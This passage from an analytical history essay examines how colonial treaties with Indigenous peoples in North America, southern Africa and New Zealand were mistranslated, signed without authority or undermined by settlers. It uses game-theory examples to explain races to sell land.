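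The agreement about land is more disputed. While negotiating Treaty 6 at Fort Carlton in 1876, Alexander Morris told the Plains Cree and their neighbours that his offer "does not take away your living" and would add to what they already had. Cree elders have since described the treaty as an agreement to share the land to the depth of a plough. Sheldon Krasowski, in *No Surrender* (2019), compares eyewitness accounts of the first seven treaties and argues that the commissioners avoided discussing the surrender clause. If he is right, even a perfect translation of the talks would not have revealed that clause.

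Some Cree leaders foresaw the loss of their land. When Morris explained that the government would set aside reserves, Poundmaker protested that the land was not a piece of pemmican for someone to cut up and hand back in little pieces. Cree chiefs had hired their own interpreter, Peter Erasmus, who recorded the remark in his memoirs. The chiefs pressed Morris for help in famines and a supply of medicines, and both promises went into the treaty. They could therefore influence the wording, but only on matters that came up in the talks.

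In 1899 the commissioners for Treaty 8, farther north, wrote in their official report that they had promised Indigenous people they would be as free to hunt and fish after the treaty as if they had never signed it. But the treaty, which the same officials signed, allowed the government to regulate hunting and take up land for settlement, mining or other purposes. Modern courts have sometimes given weight to promises of this kind, but hunters in 1900 had no practical way to enforce them.

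### Lobengula and the Rudd Concession

Lobengula, who ruled the Ndebele kingdom in what is now Zimbabwe, could not read English. On 30 October 1888 he put his mark on a grant to Charles Rudd and two companions, who were working for the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes. The grant gave the three men exclusive rights to all the metals and minerals in his kingdom, with "full power to do all things" they thought necessary to extract them. In return they offered £100 a month, 1,000 rifles, 100,000 cartridges and an armed steamboat on the Zambezi.

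The missionary Charles Helm, who interpreted, later wrote that Rudd's party had promised to bring no more than ten white men to dig and to obey the kingdom's laws, but had left these promises out of the document. Helm had favoured the concession, so he had little reason to invent them. On those terms, Lobengula would have been granting something like a licence, but the written document allowed far more.

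Within months Lobengula learned from rival Europeans what the document said. He suspended the concession, sent envoys to London and wrote to Queen Victoria that he would not recognise it. In October 1889 the British government nevertheless gave Rhodes's company a royal charter, with the concession as its main asset. The following year the company sent about 200 settlers and several hundred armed police into Mashonaland, a region where Lobengula claimed authority. It promised each settler a farm of about 3,000 acres, although even the English text of the concession granted minerals and not farmland. The company conquered Lobengula's kingdom in 1893.

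### Where misunderstanding becomes fraud

The Lenape, or Delaware, knew what selling land meant, although the Walking Purchase of 1737 is sometimes told as a story of misunderstanding. The Penn family, who owned the colony of Pennsylvania, claimed to have a deed from 1686 for as much land as a man could walk in a day and a half, but they could produce only an unsigned copy. Their agents showed Lenape leaders a misleading map, and the leaders agreed to let someone walk off the distance.

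The agents had already tested the route in secret. They had men clear a path and hired three fast walkers, one of whom covered more than 60 miles. The Lenape had expected an ordinary walk, with stops to rest, that would go perhaps half as far. The surveyors then ran the boundary to the Delaware River at an angle that took in more land. The Penns gained about 1,200 square miles.

This was deceit rather than an honest misunderstanding, because the Penns' agents knew the Lenape held a false belief and arranged matters to profit from it. Rudd's promises were also deceitful if his party never meant to keep them, which seems likely, since Rhodes wanted a colony rather than ten miners. Whether there was deceit at Waitangi depends on whether Williams or Hobson noticed how much the texts differed, and no document proves that they did. Pynchon may well have believed that he and the sellers at Agawam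 understood their bargain the same way.

### Whether an accurate translation would have helped

Accurate translation was most useful to people who could still refuse a deal. In the earlier example, holders who thought they were only sharing their land accepted 30 for something worth 80 to them. If nobody could threaten them, a good interpreter would have saved them from a heavy loss. If the settlers had a 25 percent chance of winning a war, holders who understood the deal would have demanded at least 50. But at even odds, they would have accepted 30 even if they understood the deal, because war would have left them no better off.

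Māori could have refused to sign the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. There were roughly 2,000 Europeans in New Zealand and perhaps 80,000 Māori, and Hobson had no army. If he had asked the chiefs in plain words to give up the authority to make law for their own people, many would probably have declined. Britain might then have had to offer something closer to what they thought they were signing. But Hobson proclaimed British sovereignty over the whole country in May 1840, while his agents were still collecting signatures, and by about 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori. Refusal might have gained Māori some years and a better agreement, but it would not have stopped settlers from coming.

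Colonists' taking of land in New Zealand and Mashonaland did not depend on a translator's mistake. The English and Māori texts of the Treaty of Waitangi largely agree on land, and both promised Māori that they could keep theirs until they chose to sell. The colonial government still confiscated about three million acres in the 1860s. In Mashonaland, the settlers' farms went beyond even the English wording of Lobengula's grant.

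Foner regards control of the legal system as a form of power as important as military strength, because Indians had no part in shaping the law that governed their land sales. A colonial judge or official decided what a disputed word meant, and the colony's forces carried out the decision. Ethiopia, by contrast, had an army that could defeat Italy's when it rejected Italy's reading of a mistranslated treaty in the 1890s. Even now, the Waitangi Tribunal can interpret both texts of the Treaty of Waitangi, but it can mostly only make recommendations, which Parliament is free to ignore. Te Ao Māori News reported in *Tribunal Crown governance denied Te Raki Maori authority guaranteed by Te Tiriti* (2025) that the Tribunal had found in late 2025 that the Crown denied northern Māori the authority te Tiriti guaranteed.

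The mistranslation at Waitangi may have left Māori with a stronger claim than an accurate text would have. In the Māori text, which more than 500 chiefs signed, the Queen promised to protect their chieftainship. If Williams had written *mana* in article 1 and the chiefs had still signed, their descendants would have had a written surrender of sovereignty in their own language.

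## Who signed, and for whom

In many Indigenous nations, no single person had the right to agree to a treaty for everyone else, however well an interpreter explained the terms. Towns ran their own affairs, leaders had to persuade people instead of ordering them, and a group that disliked a decision could often act independently. A buyer might therefore find several people willing to sign for all of a nation's land, though nobody had the right to sell it all.

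Arthur St Clair, governor of the Northwest Territory, had orders to buy land in southern Illinois but bought none because he could not find a nation with a clear title to it. William Henry Harrison was less careful, and in 1803 he bought southern Illinois from the Kaskaskia, who by then numbered about thirty people and wanted protection from their enemies. Kades, who describes both cases, adds that Jefferson once suggested finding the last living Peoria man, paying him enough to make him "easy for life", and taking his deed to a large tract of central Illinois.

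Under American law, people who act without authority normally cannot bind those they claim to represent, but the government that wanted the land also decided which signatures were valid.

### The race to sell

Suppose two villages share a tract of land worth 40 to each as long as neither sells. A buyer offers 50 to whichever village signs first. Settlers will then move in, and the other village will have to accept 5 for its remaining rights. If both sign at once, they get 15 each.

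| | The other village refuses | The other village sells |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 40 | 5 |
| Sell | 50 | 15 |

Each village does better by selling, whatever the other does. So both sell and end up with 15, although they could have kept land worth 40 to each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person makes the best choice for themselves and all end up worse off.

If the buyer offers the first seller only 20, a village will sell only if it thinks its neighbour is more than two-thirds likely to sell, so a village that trusts its neighbour will refuse. But trust is harder to maintain in a larger group. Suppose a village has eleven neighbours, each with an independent 10 percent chance of selling, and one sale is enough to bring in settlers. The chance that at least one neighbour sells is then 69 percent, which is above two-thirds, so the village should sell.

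Harrison used the fear of losing payment in 1804, when the Delaware and the Piankashaw both claimed southwestern Indiana and neither wanted to give it up. He got the Delaware to agree first, and the Piankashaw signed less than two weeks later so that they wouldn't lose the payments altogether. According to Kades, the United States usually paid late sellers less, and settlers on neighbouring land soon thinned out the game.

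A first seller could gain even from a low price if it made little use of the land, or if the people who signed kept much of the money.

### Fort Stanwix, 1768

In the autumn of 1768 Sir William Johnson, Britain's superintendent of Indian affairs in the north, met more than 3,000 Native people at Fort Stanwix in New York to settle a boundary with the colonies. Six chiefs signed the deed, one for each nation of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, confederacy. They also signed for the Shawnee, Delaware and Mingo. For £10,460 in money and goods, they gave up land that included most of present-day Kentucky and West Virginia. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Fort Stanwix* describes this land as the ancestral home of the Shawnee, Delaware and Cherokee.

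The Haudenosaunee said their warriors had conquered the country as far as the Tennessee River. General Thomas Gage, who commanded the British army in North America, did not think such a conquest entitled them to sell Shawnee land.

The official record, in University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Treaty of Fort Stanwix*, shows that the chiefs were more reluctant to sell land near their homes than land farther away. They told Johnson he could not expect them to part with "what lies at our Doors". The Oneida gave up a small area near the fort only after days of argument, for $600 and private payments to individuals. South of the Ohio, the Haudenosaunee asked to sell more than Johnson had proposed. London had told him to end the boundary at the Kanawha River, but he let them extend it hundreds of miles farther west.

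The Haudenosaunee had good reasons to sell distant land. World History Commons' *Excerpts from the Treaty of Fort Stanwix (1768)* notes that the English continued to recognize their sovereignty, at the expense of the western nations. The sale also drew settlers away from Haudenosaunee villages. Johnson speculated in land himself, and the National Park Service's *1768 Boundary Line Treaty of Fort Stanwix* suggests that he also wanted to keep the western nations from uniting. During the talks, several chiefs told him of Shawnee messages calling for a joint attack on the English.

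Sobol (2016) writes in *Virginia Looking Westward* that the people who lived on the ceded land were absent and received nothing for it. The official record does list Shawnee and Delaware leaders as present, but none of them signed. In 1769 the Shawnee, Delaware and Mingo complained to other western nations about the sale. Johnson answered that the Haudenosaunee were the "Lords of the Soil". The Board of Trade, which advised the British government on the colonies, told him to renegotiate the line, and he refused.

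Virginians moved into Kentucky, and war broke out in 1774. The Shawnee and their allies lost, and the peace treaty gave Virginia the land south of the Ohio. Cornstalk, a Shawnee leader who had helped make that peace, later told the Continental Congress, "We never sold you our Lands", according to Colonial Williamsburg's *The Shawnee-Dunmore War* (2024).

### Fort Wayne, 1809

Harrison made his largest purchase in Indiana at Fort Wayne in September 1809, when leaders of the Miami, Eel River, Delaware and Potawatomi ceded about 3 million acres. The State of Indiana's *Treaty with the Delawares etc 1809* describes the Delaware and Potawatomi as allies of the Miami and Eel River tribes. Yet the Delaware and Potawatomi each got $500 a year, the same as the Miami. They gave up less than the Miami for the same payment, so they had good reason to urge the Miami to sell.

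The Delaware lived along the White River at the invitation of the Miami, who had been reluctant to give them title, according to the National Archives' *Treaty of Fort Wayne*. The treaty also recognised the Delaware as co-owners of the land.

The Miami first refused to sell, then asked for the price Americans charged each other for land, at least $2 an acre. Harrison threatened to end the council. The treaty's yearly payments were together worth $35,000 at 5 percent interest. With $5,200 in goods, the price came to about 1.3 cents an acre.

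Harrison left two other nations until afterwards. The sale of the main tract required the Wea's consent, which they gave in October for $300 a year and $1,500 at once. The Kickapoo agreed to the sale of another tract in December. By then, refusing would have meant standing alone against the United States and four of their neighbours.

Tecumseh, a Shawnee leader building an alliance against further land sales, confronted Harrison at Vincennes in August 1810. In the version of his speech in *Address to Governor William Henry Harrison*, he argued that all Native peoples owned the land in common, so no tribe could sell part of it. "Those that did sell did not own it," he said. He accused the Americans of assigning separate tracts to separate tribes to turn them against each other. He said that the Wea had given in because they were so few, and that Winnemac, a Potawatomi signer, had pushed the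 treaty through with threats. Tecumseh wanted to take power from the village chiefs who sold land, and he warned that he would punish any who did it again.

Common ownership would have stopped the race to sell, because one group's signature would not have been enough to sell land. American law had already reduced the possible buyers to one, and Tecumseh wanted to do the same for the sellers. The nations north of the Ohio had raised the idea in 1786, when they told Congress that land cessions needed the consent of their whole alliance.

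Harrison replied that the land belonged to the Miami and that the Shawnee had no right to control what the Miami did with it. The argument suited him, but the difficulty was real. The Miami had never agreed to share ownership with every other nation, and Tecumseh's rule would have let outsiders block a sale that all the Miami wanted.

Harrison kept the land. In November 1811 he led troops against Prophetstown, the alliance's main settlement, while Tecumseh was away seeking allies in the South. American forces killed Tecumseh in 1813, and the alliance fell apart.

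### Indian Springs, 1825

The Creeks had a national council and a law that punished unauthorised land sales with death. In December 1824 the council refused to sell any more land. The American commissioners then turned to William McIntosh, a council member who was not a principal chief and had taken bribes before, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Treaty of Indian Springs (1825)*.

In February 1825, at a resort he owned, McIntosh agreed to cede all remaining Creek land in Georgia and 3 million acres in Alabama for $400,000 and land in the West. About half the money was for him and his friends. About fifty Creeks had come with him, and only a handful were headmen. The *Creek Treaty of 1825* nevertheless calls the signers "the Chiefs of the Creek Nation in Council assembled". The Senate approved it 23 days after the signing.

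The council sent men to execute McIntosh, and they killed him and two others at the end of April. In June it pardoned his followers and invited them home. Most of the chiefs protested to Washington, and President John Quincy Adams ordered an investigation. In January 1826 the U.S. government signed a new treaty with the Creek council's delegates that declared the old one "null and void", which was very unusual.

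In the next article of the new treaty, the Creeks ceded most of the same land in Georgia. The general who had investigated the fraud accepted that McIntosh had no authority to sell, but he still urged the Creeks to sell and move west.

The protest got the Creeks much better terms. The *Treaty with the Creeks, 1826* and its supplement gave the nation $247,600 plus $20,000 a year indefinitely, worth nearly $650,000 in total at 5 percent interest. Under the first treaty, Creeks outside McIntosh's circle would have received only about $200,000, for more land. The nation also kept its 3 million acres in Alabama, but only until 1832. After Alabama extended its laws over the territory, the Creeks ceded everything they still held east of the Mississippi.

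The new treaty also offered McIntosh's followers up to $100,000 for their "exertions" in obtaining the first one, and the Creek nation had to compensate them for damage to their property. Any faction considering signing without authority could see that the United States might reward it even after admitting the sale was invalid.

McIntosh had some reason to think the Creeks could not stay in Georgia. In 1802 the federal government had promised the state that it would remove the Indians there, and many of his followers wanted to go west. He may have believed that a sale was the best choice for the nation, but that does not explain why his friends' share of the price was so large.

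### New Echota and the Treaty Party

The Cherokees had a written constitution and an elected government, which rejected removal. In December 1835 about 500 of the nation's 16,000 people met American officials at New Echota, Georgia. Twenty men signed a treaty that exchanged 7 million acres in the East for $5 million and land in present-day Oklahoma. No officer of the Cherokee Nation took part, according to a history in the University of Utah's collections.

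The signers belonged to the Treaty Party, led by Major Ridge, his son John Ridge and Elias Boudinot, the former editor of the Cherokee newspaper. All three had opposed removal until about 1832, when they concluded that President Andrew Jackson would never protect the Cherokees from Georgia. They thought the nation would lose its land whatever it did, and that a sale would at least bring money and a new country.

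Boudinot argued that a minority could justly act for a majority that did not understand its danger. He had resigned from the newspaper because John Ross, the principal chief, would not let him print the case for removal. He therefore had some grounds to say that most Cherokees had never had a fair chance to consider it.

On this view, the Treaty Party disagreed with Ross about what would happen if the nation refused, and was not racing to sell before its rivals. If a village has only a one in ten chance of keeping land worth 40, holding out is worth 4, and it should accept an offer of 20 whatever its neighbours do. The party did not undercut the nation's price either. The official delegation had already asked the Senate to name a sum, and the Senate had answered that it would pay no more than $5 million. The delegation then insisted on taking the matter back to a general council of the nation,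 according to the preamble in the Museum of the New South's *Cherokee Treaty at New Echota, Georgia*. But the Treaty Party's leaders had a personal interest, because Georgia officials protected the leaders' property while settlers were taking other Cherokees' farms.

Ross wrote to Congress to oppose the treaty, and Cherokees sent petitions against it. Some accounts put the number of signatures close to the whole population. A pencilled note on the National Archives' *Cherokee Petition in Protest of the New Echota Treaty* puts the number at 3,352, which is still more than 160 times the number who signed the treaty. In May 1836 the Senate approved the treaty by 31 votes to 15. Approval required a two-thirds majority, so one more vote against would have defeated it.

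In 1838 the army forced out the Cherokees who had stayed, and about 4,000 people died during the removal. The following year, other Cherokees killed both Ridges and Boudinot. Major Ridge had known the penalty for selling land. Doublehead, the chief who warned about American plans at the Creek council in 1803, later sold Cherokee land, and in 1807 Ridge helped to kill him, partly for that reason.

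The Treaty Party was probably right that the Cherokees could not have kept their land in Georgia for long. The United States also removed most of the Creeks, Choctaws, Chickasaws and Seminoles, whether they signed or fought. Still, the Senate vote was so close that the treaty might well have failed, leaving the government without a treaty to enforce in 1838. The Cherokees might then have gained time or better terms. The signers staked the whole nation's future on their own prediction, which its elected leaders had rejected.

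### Ten owners in New Zealand

In New Zealand, property law could make a few members of a community its only legal landowners. Under the Native Lands Act of 1865, the Native Land Court could name no more than ten owners for a block of less than 5,000 acres. A tribe could hold a larger block in its own name, but the court rarely allowed this and usually listed ten people or fewer. Many Māori regarded these people as trustees for their relatives, but they legally owned the land and could sell or mortgage it without asking anyone else.

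The Heretaunga block covered about 19,000 acres. It had ten legal owners, but far more people had customary rights in it. Buyers approached the owners separately. A chief named Tareha sold his share first, and most of the others followed in 1870.

The colonial court had given the ten owners the right to sell, so the buyers did not need to find someone willing to break the community's law, as the American commissioners had with McIntosh. This made the sales harder to challenge. Hawke's Bay Māori campaigned in the 1870s to overturn such purchases. A government commission heard their complaints in 1873 but did not return the land.

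Parliament changed the rule that year to require the court to list every owner. Fewer people then lost their rights through being left out, but there were now many more possible sellers. The government, in particular, could buy shares from individuals one at a time and then ask the court to divide the block. Relatives who refused to sell kept their shares but might have to pay for another survey and hearing, so an owner who expected the others to sell had less reason to refuse.

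### What unity required

Members of a nation or an alliance could refuse together only if they could make separate deals worthless. Kades thinks Indian nations could not do this because they could not support enough full-time officials to settle quarrels and manage a large alliance. Their negotiators also had less practice. A leading chief might negotiate two or three major treaties in a lifetime, while Harrison negotiated 13 between 1803 and 1815.

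This explanation works better for the villages of Indiana than for the Creeks and Cherokees, who had national governments and laws against unauthorised sales. In both nations, people killed the men who had broken those laws, but the killings did not bring back the land. A nation could decide by law who was allowed to sell land, but it also needed the United States to respect that decision.

Alliances between nations were also difficult because their members faced different risks. In a war, a nation next to the settlements would lose its crops and towns first, while one farther away might lose nothing for years. The other nations might have had to share their hunting grounds with the exposed nation, or send fighters to defend it, to keep it from selling land. Old conflicts made this help harder to arrange. The Haudenosaunee and the Cherokees had made peace only months before the Fort Stanwix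 treaty, and Johnson had wanted them to go on fighting.

In 1803 the four large southern nations agreed to sell land only by common consent. They broke that agreement in 1805, when each of them ceded land in a separate treaty.

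## Why governments did not hold back their settlers

A treaty could fail even when every owner of the land had signed it, if the colonial government did not control its own settlers. Officials in London or Washington promised Indigenous nations that they would keep settlers behind a boundary, but farmers, miners and land dealers crossed it anyway and took the land.

Governments had reasons to stop squatters even if they cared little about treaties. Squatters kept the farms they cleared, while other people faced reprisals and, as Jefferson had complained, paid for the war. Kades cites a British general who thought fighting the Indians would cost more than the whole frontier population was worth.

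Governments may have failed to hold back their settlers because they could not or because they did not much want to. A government that lacked only the means would have used any cheap method it could find, and would have stopped more settlers as its army grew. A government that lacked the will would have turned down cheap methods and evicted intruders mainly when that served some other purpose.

### The Proclamation of 1763

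In 1763 an alliance of Indian nations attacked British forts around the Great Lakes and in the Ohio country. That October the Royal Proclamation forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachian Mountains and ordered those already there to leave. Four years later John Stuart, the superintendent of Indian affairs in the south, was still telling everyone to "pay due Obedience to his Majesty's Proclamation" in a Georgia Gazette notice (reproduced in Adverts 250 Project's *August 12*, 2017).

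A month after that notice, George Washington wrote to William Crawford, who lived near the Pennsylvania frontier. He called the Proclamation "a temporary expedient to quiet the Minds of the Indians" and expected it to lapse within a few years (*Letter from George Washington to William Crawford (September 17, 1767)*). He asked Crawford to look for good land beyond the line while pretending to hunt game, and to mark it to keep others off. Washington would pay for the surveys and obtain the titles as soon as the law allowed, and Crawford would get a share.

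Washington reasoned that anyone who waited for the ban to end would find the best land gone. He wanted his plan to claim land early kept secret, partly because he feared that others would copy it. A ban that people expect to be temporary can therefore start a race to break it.

British soldiers and colonial officials tried to evict settlers in the 1760s, but the settlers came back. The Fort Stanwix purchase moved the boundary west in 1768, and in 1772 the army abandoned Fort Pitt, its main post in the region, to save money.

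By 1783 Washington saw western settlement from the government's point of view. In *George Washington to James Duane, September 7, 1783*, he warned that letting speculators and scattered settlers overrun the West would cause disputes with the Indians and among Americans, to enrich "a few avaricious Men".

### Harmar's evictions

In September 1783 Congress forbade settlement on Indian land north of the Ohio River. It hoped to pay its war debts by acquiring and selling this land, so squatters threatened its income as well as the peace.

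Josiah Harmar, whose militia would lose to the northern alliance in 1790, had the job of evicting them. His letter of 1 May 1785, in Papers of the War Department's *Monthly Return for Pennsylvania and Jersey Troops; Requests More Exploration Time*, describes the first attempt. He sent a junior officer down the river with twenty men and food for fifteen days, and they turned back after about seventy miles. Sixty-six settlers then signed a request for more time, and Harmar gave them a month. He told Congress that when the month ended he could clear settlers only within 150 miles of his fort, and that the number farther down the river was growing daily.

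On later expeditions, soldiers burned cabins and tore up crops. The settlers fled across the river and returned when the soldiers left. Some came back even after the army had destroyed their farms three times, according to Kades, and Harmar told Washington that the effort was hopeless. *Report from Colonel Josiah Harmar* records that his officers were still evicting people in May 1787. Congress wanted the squatters gone for its own financial reasons and sent the few soldiers it had, so this is a fairly clear case of a government that was unable to hold back its settlers.

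Congress could also refuse squatters a legal title forever, which required no soldiers. Suppose a family does $100 worth of work clearing a farm that would be worth $500 with a title. If soldiers burn the cabin, rebuilding costs another $50. Leaving aside the value of the crops, a family that is certain to lose its cabin once will still gain on average if its chance of eventually getting the title is above 30 percent.

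Over the next half-century, Congress made those odds much better. In 1813 it gave squatters in Illinois the first chance to buy their farms at a fixed price, and it passed similar laws for other regions. In 1841 it extended this privilege to surveyed public land in general. Kades notes that Congress eventually rewarded even people who had settled before the government acquired the land from its Indian owners.

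The two main political pressures on Congress were the need for revenue and the need for votes. Both were reasons to acquire more land from Indian nations, although they conflicted over squatters, because evicting those who had not paid would protect revenue but lose votes. Land sales usually brought in much less than taxes on imports, but in 1836 they supplied nearly half of federal revenue.

Murtazashvili's *Property rights, selective enforcement, and the destruction of wealth on Indian lands* adds that squatters formed clubs to protect each other's claims. The squatters were so numerous and persistent that the government found it easier to recognise their claims than to keep evicting them. On this account, the government was at first unable to stop the squatters and gradually adopted a policy of accepting their claims.

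### Laws that punished almost nobody

Between 1790 and 1834 Congress passed a series of Trade and Intercourse Acts, which banned private purchases of Indian land, required traders to have licences, and provided for punishing crimes that settlers and Indians committed against each other. From 1796 the president could use troops to remove settlers from Indian land. According to *Federal Sovereignty*, Henry Knox, the secretary of war, wanted the federal government to act as a neutral judge between settlers and Indians, but the effort largely failed.

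Reid (1963), drawing on a study by the historian Francis Paul Prucha, explains in *Conflict and Injustice* that on the frontier it was almost impossible to find a prosecutor who would charge an intruder or a jury that would convict one. Army officers who removed squatters risked being sued in local courts. Kades cites a land official in St Louis who doubted that even five militiamen in the territory would turn out to remove squatters from public land.

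Juries were just as reluctant to punish violence. In 1801 William Henry Harrison complained that most frontiersmen thought killing Indians highly praiseworthy. *Justice on a Changing Frontier* (Edmunds 1997) examines a rare exception. In 1824 settlers in Indiana murdered nine people from a Seneca and Shawnee community that had supported the United States in the War of 1812. A jury convicted the killers, and the state executed three of them.

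The more established settlers in the area had feared retaliation and arrested the suspects themselves. The federal government paid the considerable cost of holding the prisoners. It was negotiating with the victims' community for its remaining land in Ohio and did not want the murders to spoil the talks. The law worked in this case because both the local settlers and the government had something to gain from enforcing it.

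A New York law provided for the summary removal of white intruders from Indian land, without a jury, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1858. The Indians had to show only that they possessed the land, not that they owned it, according to the text of the decision on Justia. Such a law was easier to enforce on a small reservation in a settled state than along hundreds of miles of frontier.

Elsewhere the federal government turned down stronger penalties. In 1817 General Andrew Jackson wanted soldiers to seize squatters' cattle and horses, which were most of what they owned. He had found that destroying their farms was useless because they returned within days. The War Department replied that the law did not authorise this and that the federal court in Tennessee would probably not support it. The department could have asked Congress to change the law. When settlers killed Indians, the government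 often paid the victims' families instead of punishing the killers, usually $100 to $200 for each death.

A later law set a $1,000 penalty for returning to Indian land after being removed, but few intruders could pay it. In 1881 a federal judge imposed the penalty on David Payne, who led several attempts to settle in Indian Territory, now part of Oklahoma, but Payne had no property to seize. The commissioner of Indian affairs asked Congress to make the offence punishable by prison. Congress instead moved the area to another court's jurisdiction, where a judge threw out a new criminal charge against Payne. By then the United States had a professional army and railways, so a lack of means cannot explain why Congress left the penalty unchanged.

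Prucha found that the government tried harder to remove intruders when Indian nations objected strongly enough to threaten war, or when it wanted to win their goodwill before asking for more land. Its efforts also depended on how many troops it had. He concluded that the government sincerely wanted to prevent illegal settlement "only up to a point".

Kades takes another sign of the government's unwillingness from the economist Jennifer Roback. The government enforced its ban on private purchases of Indian land much better than its ban on squatting. But this comparison is weaker than it looks, as Roback partly acknowledged, because courts could enforce the ban on purchases by refusing to recognise a deed, while removing a squatter took soldiers.

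Juries could also refuse to convict even when jurors were not hostile to the people the law protected. In the 1870s the Cherokee Nation, by then in Indian Territory, tried to keep out white labourers by charging for work permits. When it raised the fee to $25 a month, Cherokee farmers who needed the workers ignored the law. No jury would convict them, and the nation eventually settled on a fee of 50 cents.

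### Georgia and the Cherokees

In Georgia, the state government sided with the intruders. Gold miners rushed onto Cherokee land in 1829, and from June 1830 the state claimed that its laws applied there and Cherokee laws did not. Federal troops had begun removing the miners, but that autumn Georgia's governor asked Jackson, who was now president, to withdraw the troops, and he did.

Jackson had already asked Congress for a law to move the eastern nations west. The Removal Act let the president offer them land beyond the Mississippi in exchange for their own, and on paper it required their consent. The House of Representatives, where the Cherokees, Creeks and Choctaws had no vote, passed it in May 1830 by 102 votes to 97. The Constitution counted three-fifths of enslaved people when dividing up House seats, which gave the slave states about twenty extra members and probably decided the vote.

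The Indian Removal Act passed only narrowly, which shows that many Americans wanted the government to keep its promises. But the act could put pressure on the Cherokees without authorising force, because they had to choose between exchanging their land and staying under a state government that refused to let them testify against white people in court.

Georgia also required white people living on Cherokee land to get a licence and swear loyalty to the state. Samuel Worcester, a missionary who supported the Cherokees, refused, and a Georgia court sentenced him to four years of hard labour. In March 1832, the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the state's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia, which had not sent a lawyer to argue its case, kept Worcester in prison and held a lottery that gave Cherokee land to its own citizens.

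Jackson wrote to a friend that the decision was stillborn because the court could not make Georgia obey. He had not yet disobeyed anything in a narrow legal sense, because the court had ended its session and could not order further enforcement until it met again the following year. But he did not offer to protect the Cherokees in the meantime and went on urging them to leave.

Jackson responded very differently to South Carolina, which in November 1832 declared federal taxes on imports void within its borders. He asked Congress for power to collect them by force, and Congress gave it to him in March 1833. He was willing to threaten a state with the army when federal revenue and authority were at stake. His defenders could reply that confronting Georgia as well might have driven it to join South Carolina. Jackson's allies did press for a settlement, and Georgia freed Worcester in January 1833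 after he dropped his case.

The United States had enough soldiers on Cherokee land to remove the Cherokees. Access Genealogy lists 3,926 American soldiers in its entry for a Cherokee war in 1837, and estimates of the force that carried out the Treaty of New Echota the next year reach about 7,000, including militia. A much smaller force might have removed the miners in 1830 if Jackson had let it stay.

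### Settlers as a border force

Governments may have used settlers to take land, rather than failing to control them. Allen (1991), in *Homesteading and Property Rights*, argues that homesteading, the policy of giving land to people who lived on it and farmed it, was a way to hire people to occupy disputed territory. Once thousands of armed farmers lived in an area, its Indian owners had little chance of winning it back, and the government had saved the cost of an army.

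The clearest example is the Armed Occupation Act of 1842, which the United States passed while trying to end a long war with the Seminoles in Florida. The Act offered 160 acres to any man able to bear arms who would settle south of Gainesville and farm there for five years. Within two years the government had issued 1,048 permits, covering 167,680 of the 200,000 acres available. Colonial governments had made similar offers, and the United States gave away land in other contested regions before the much larger Homestead Act of 1862. *Establishing Economic Property Rights by Giving Away an Empire* (Allen 2019) extends the argument to the land that Congress granted railway companies.

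This theory explains why the government defended even squatters who had provoked a war. Kades thinks the government needed a reputation for protecting everyone on the frontier, or new settlers would not come. The theory fits Florida in 1842, when a stronger government could benefit from squatters, much better than Ohio in 1785, when Congress feared they would start a war it could not afford and Harmar's soldiers burned their cabins.

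Most homesteading happened after the wars. Allen and Leonard (2024), in *Late Homesteading*, count about 1.27 million homesteads in sixteen western states, 63 percent of them after 1895. They argue that by then the threat to the government's hold on the land was legal. The United States had taken large areas without a valid treaty, and a court might one day rule against it. If farmers already lived there, the court would probably order payment instead of returning the land.

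To test this, they used an 1899 government survey of land cessions to separate land that nations had ceded more or less voluntarily from land the government had taken. Among plots that settlers claimed after 1895, those on taken land were about 8 percentage points more likely to be homesteads rather than cash purchases, after allowing for soil, terrain and distance from railways. In Montana, 84 percent of the land that officials set aside for larger homesteads up to 1912 was taken land.

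These results fit the theory but do not prove that officials had this plan. Cash buyers paid at least $1.25 an acre, so people tended to homestead land worth less than that. Allen and Leonard themselves argue that doubtful titles made taken land cheaper, and cheap land would have attracted homesteaders whatever Congress intended. The timing also fits the theory less well. In 1903 the Supreme Court reduced the legal threat by ruling that Congress could override Indian treaties, yet homesteading kept growing.

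Whatever the motive, settlement made the losses harder to reverse. In 1984 the Supreme Court acknowledged that a reservation might have shrunk in fact where large numbers of settlers had moved into part of it, even if no law had clearly reduced it.

### Whether distant rulers restrained settlers more

According to Foner, Banner sees American independence as a turning point, which suggests that distant rulers restrain settlers better than governments the settlers elect. Indigenous leaders in several British colonies evidently agreed, since they bypassed local officials and appealed to London.

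American independence is a poor test of this idea by itself, because land loss might well have sped up under any government. Colonists were already ignoring the Proclamation under British rule, and they founded the first lasting settlements in Kentucky before the colonies declared independence. The settler population was also growing quickly, and France was no longer competing for Indian allies.

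New Zealand provides a second test, because settlers there gained power in stages. They had their own parliament by 1854, but the governor, whom London appointed, kept control of policy towards Māori. Distant rule did not prevent war. In 1860 Governor Thomas Gore Browne started a war in Taranaki by insisting on a disputed land purchase, and in 1863 his successor, George Grey, invaded the Waikato region with an army made up largely of British soldiers.

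In the first half of the 1860s, the British government handed Māori policy over to the settlers' ministers, mainly because it wanted the colony to pay for its own wars. In December 1863, the settlers' parliament passed the law that allowed mass confiscation of Māori land. The British government had misgivings and asked for limits, but let the law stand. The British commander, Duncan Cameron, came to believe that the war was serving the settlers' desire for land, and resigned in 1865. The British government was more reluctant than the colony to take land, but it was not willing to spend much to prevent it.

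Settlers in California defeated federal Indian policy without controlling it. The United States took California from Mexico in 1848, and the gold rush brought in tens of thousands of miners. In 1851 and early 1852 three federal commissioners signed eighteen treaties with Indigenous groups across the state. The groups gave up most of their land in return for reservations of about 7.5 million acres and food, livestock and other goods.

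California had become a state in 1850, so it had two senators. Its legislature objected that the reservations contained valuable farmland and gold, and its senators opposed the treaties. In July 1852 the Senate rejected all eighteen treaties and ordered them kept secret, and they remained so until 1905. Washington was more than two thousand miles from the gold fields, but the distance did not help the Native peoples who had signed them, because only the settlers had votes there.

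Many of those people had neither their old land nor the promised reservations. California's Indigenous population fell from about 150,000 in the mid-1840s to about 30,000 by 1870, through disease, hunger, forced labour and killing. The state paid for militia campaigns against them, and Congress repaid much of the cost.

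## How treaty promises fared as power shifted

Unlike the California treaties, most treaties that Indigenous nations signed came into force, and some had good terms. A government that feared a war had reason to offer those terms and keep to them for a while. Twenty years later, with more settlers, more soldiers and a railway, the same government could often gain more by breaking the treaty, and the Indigenous nation could no longer punish it for doing so.

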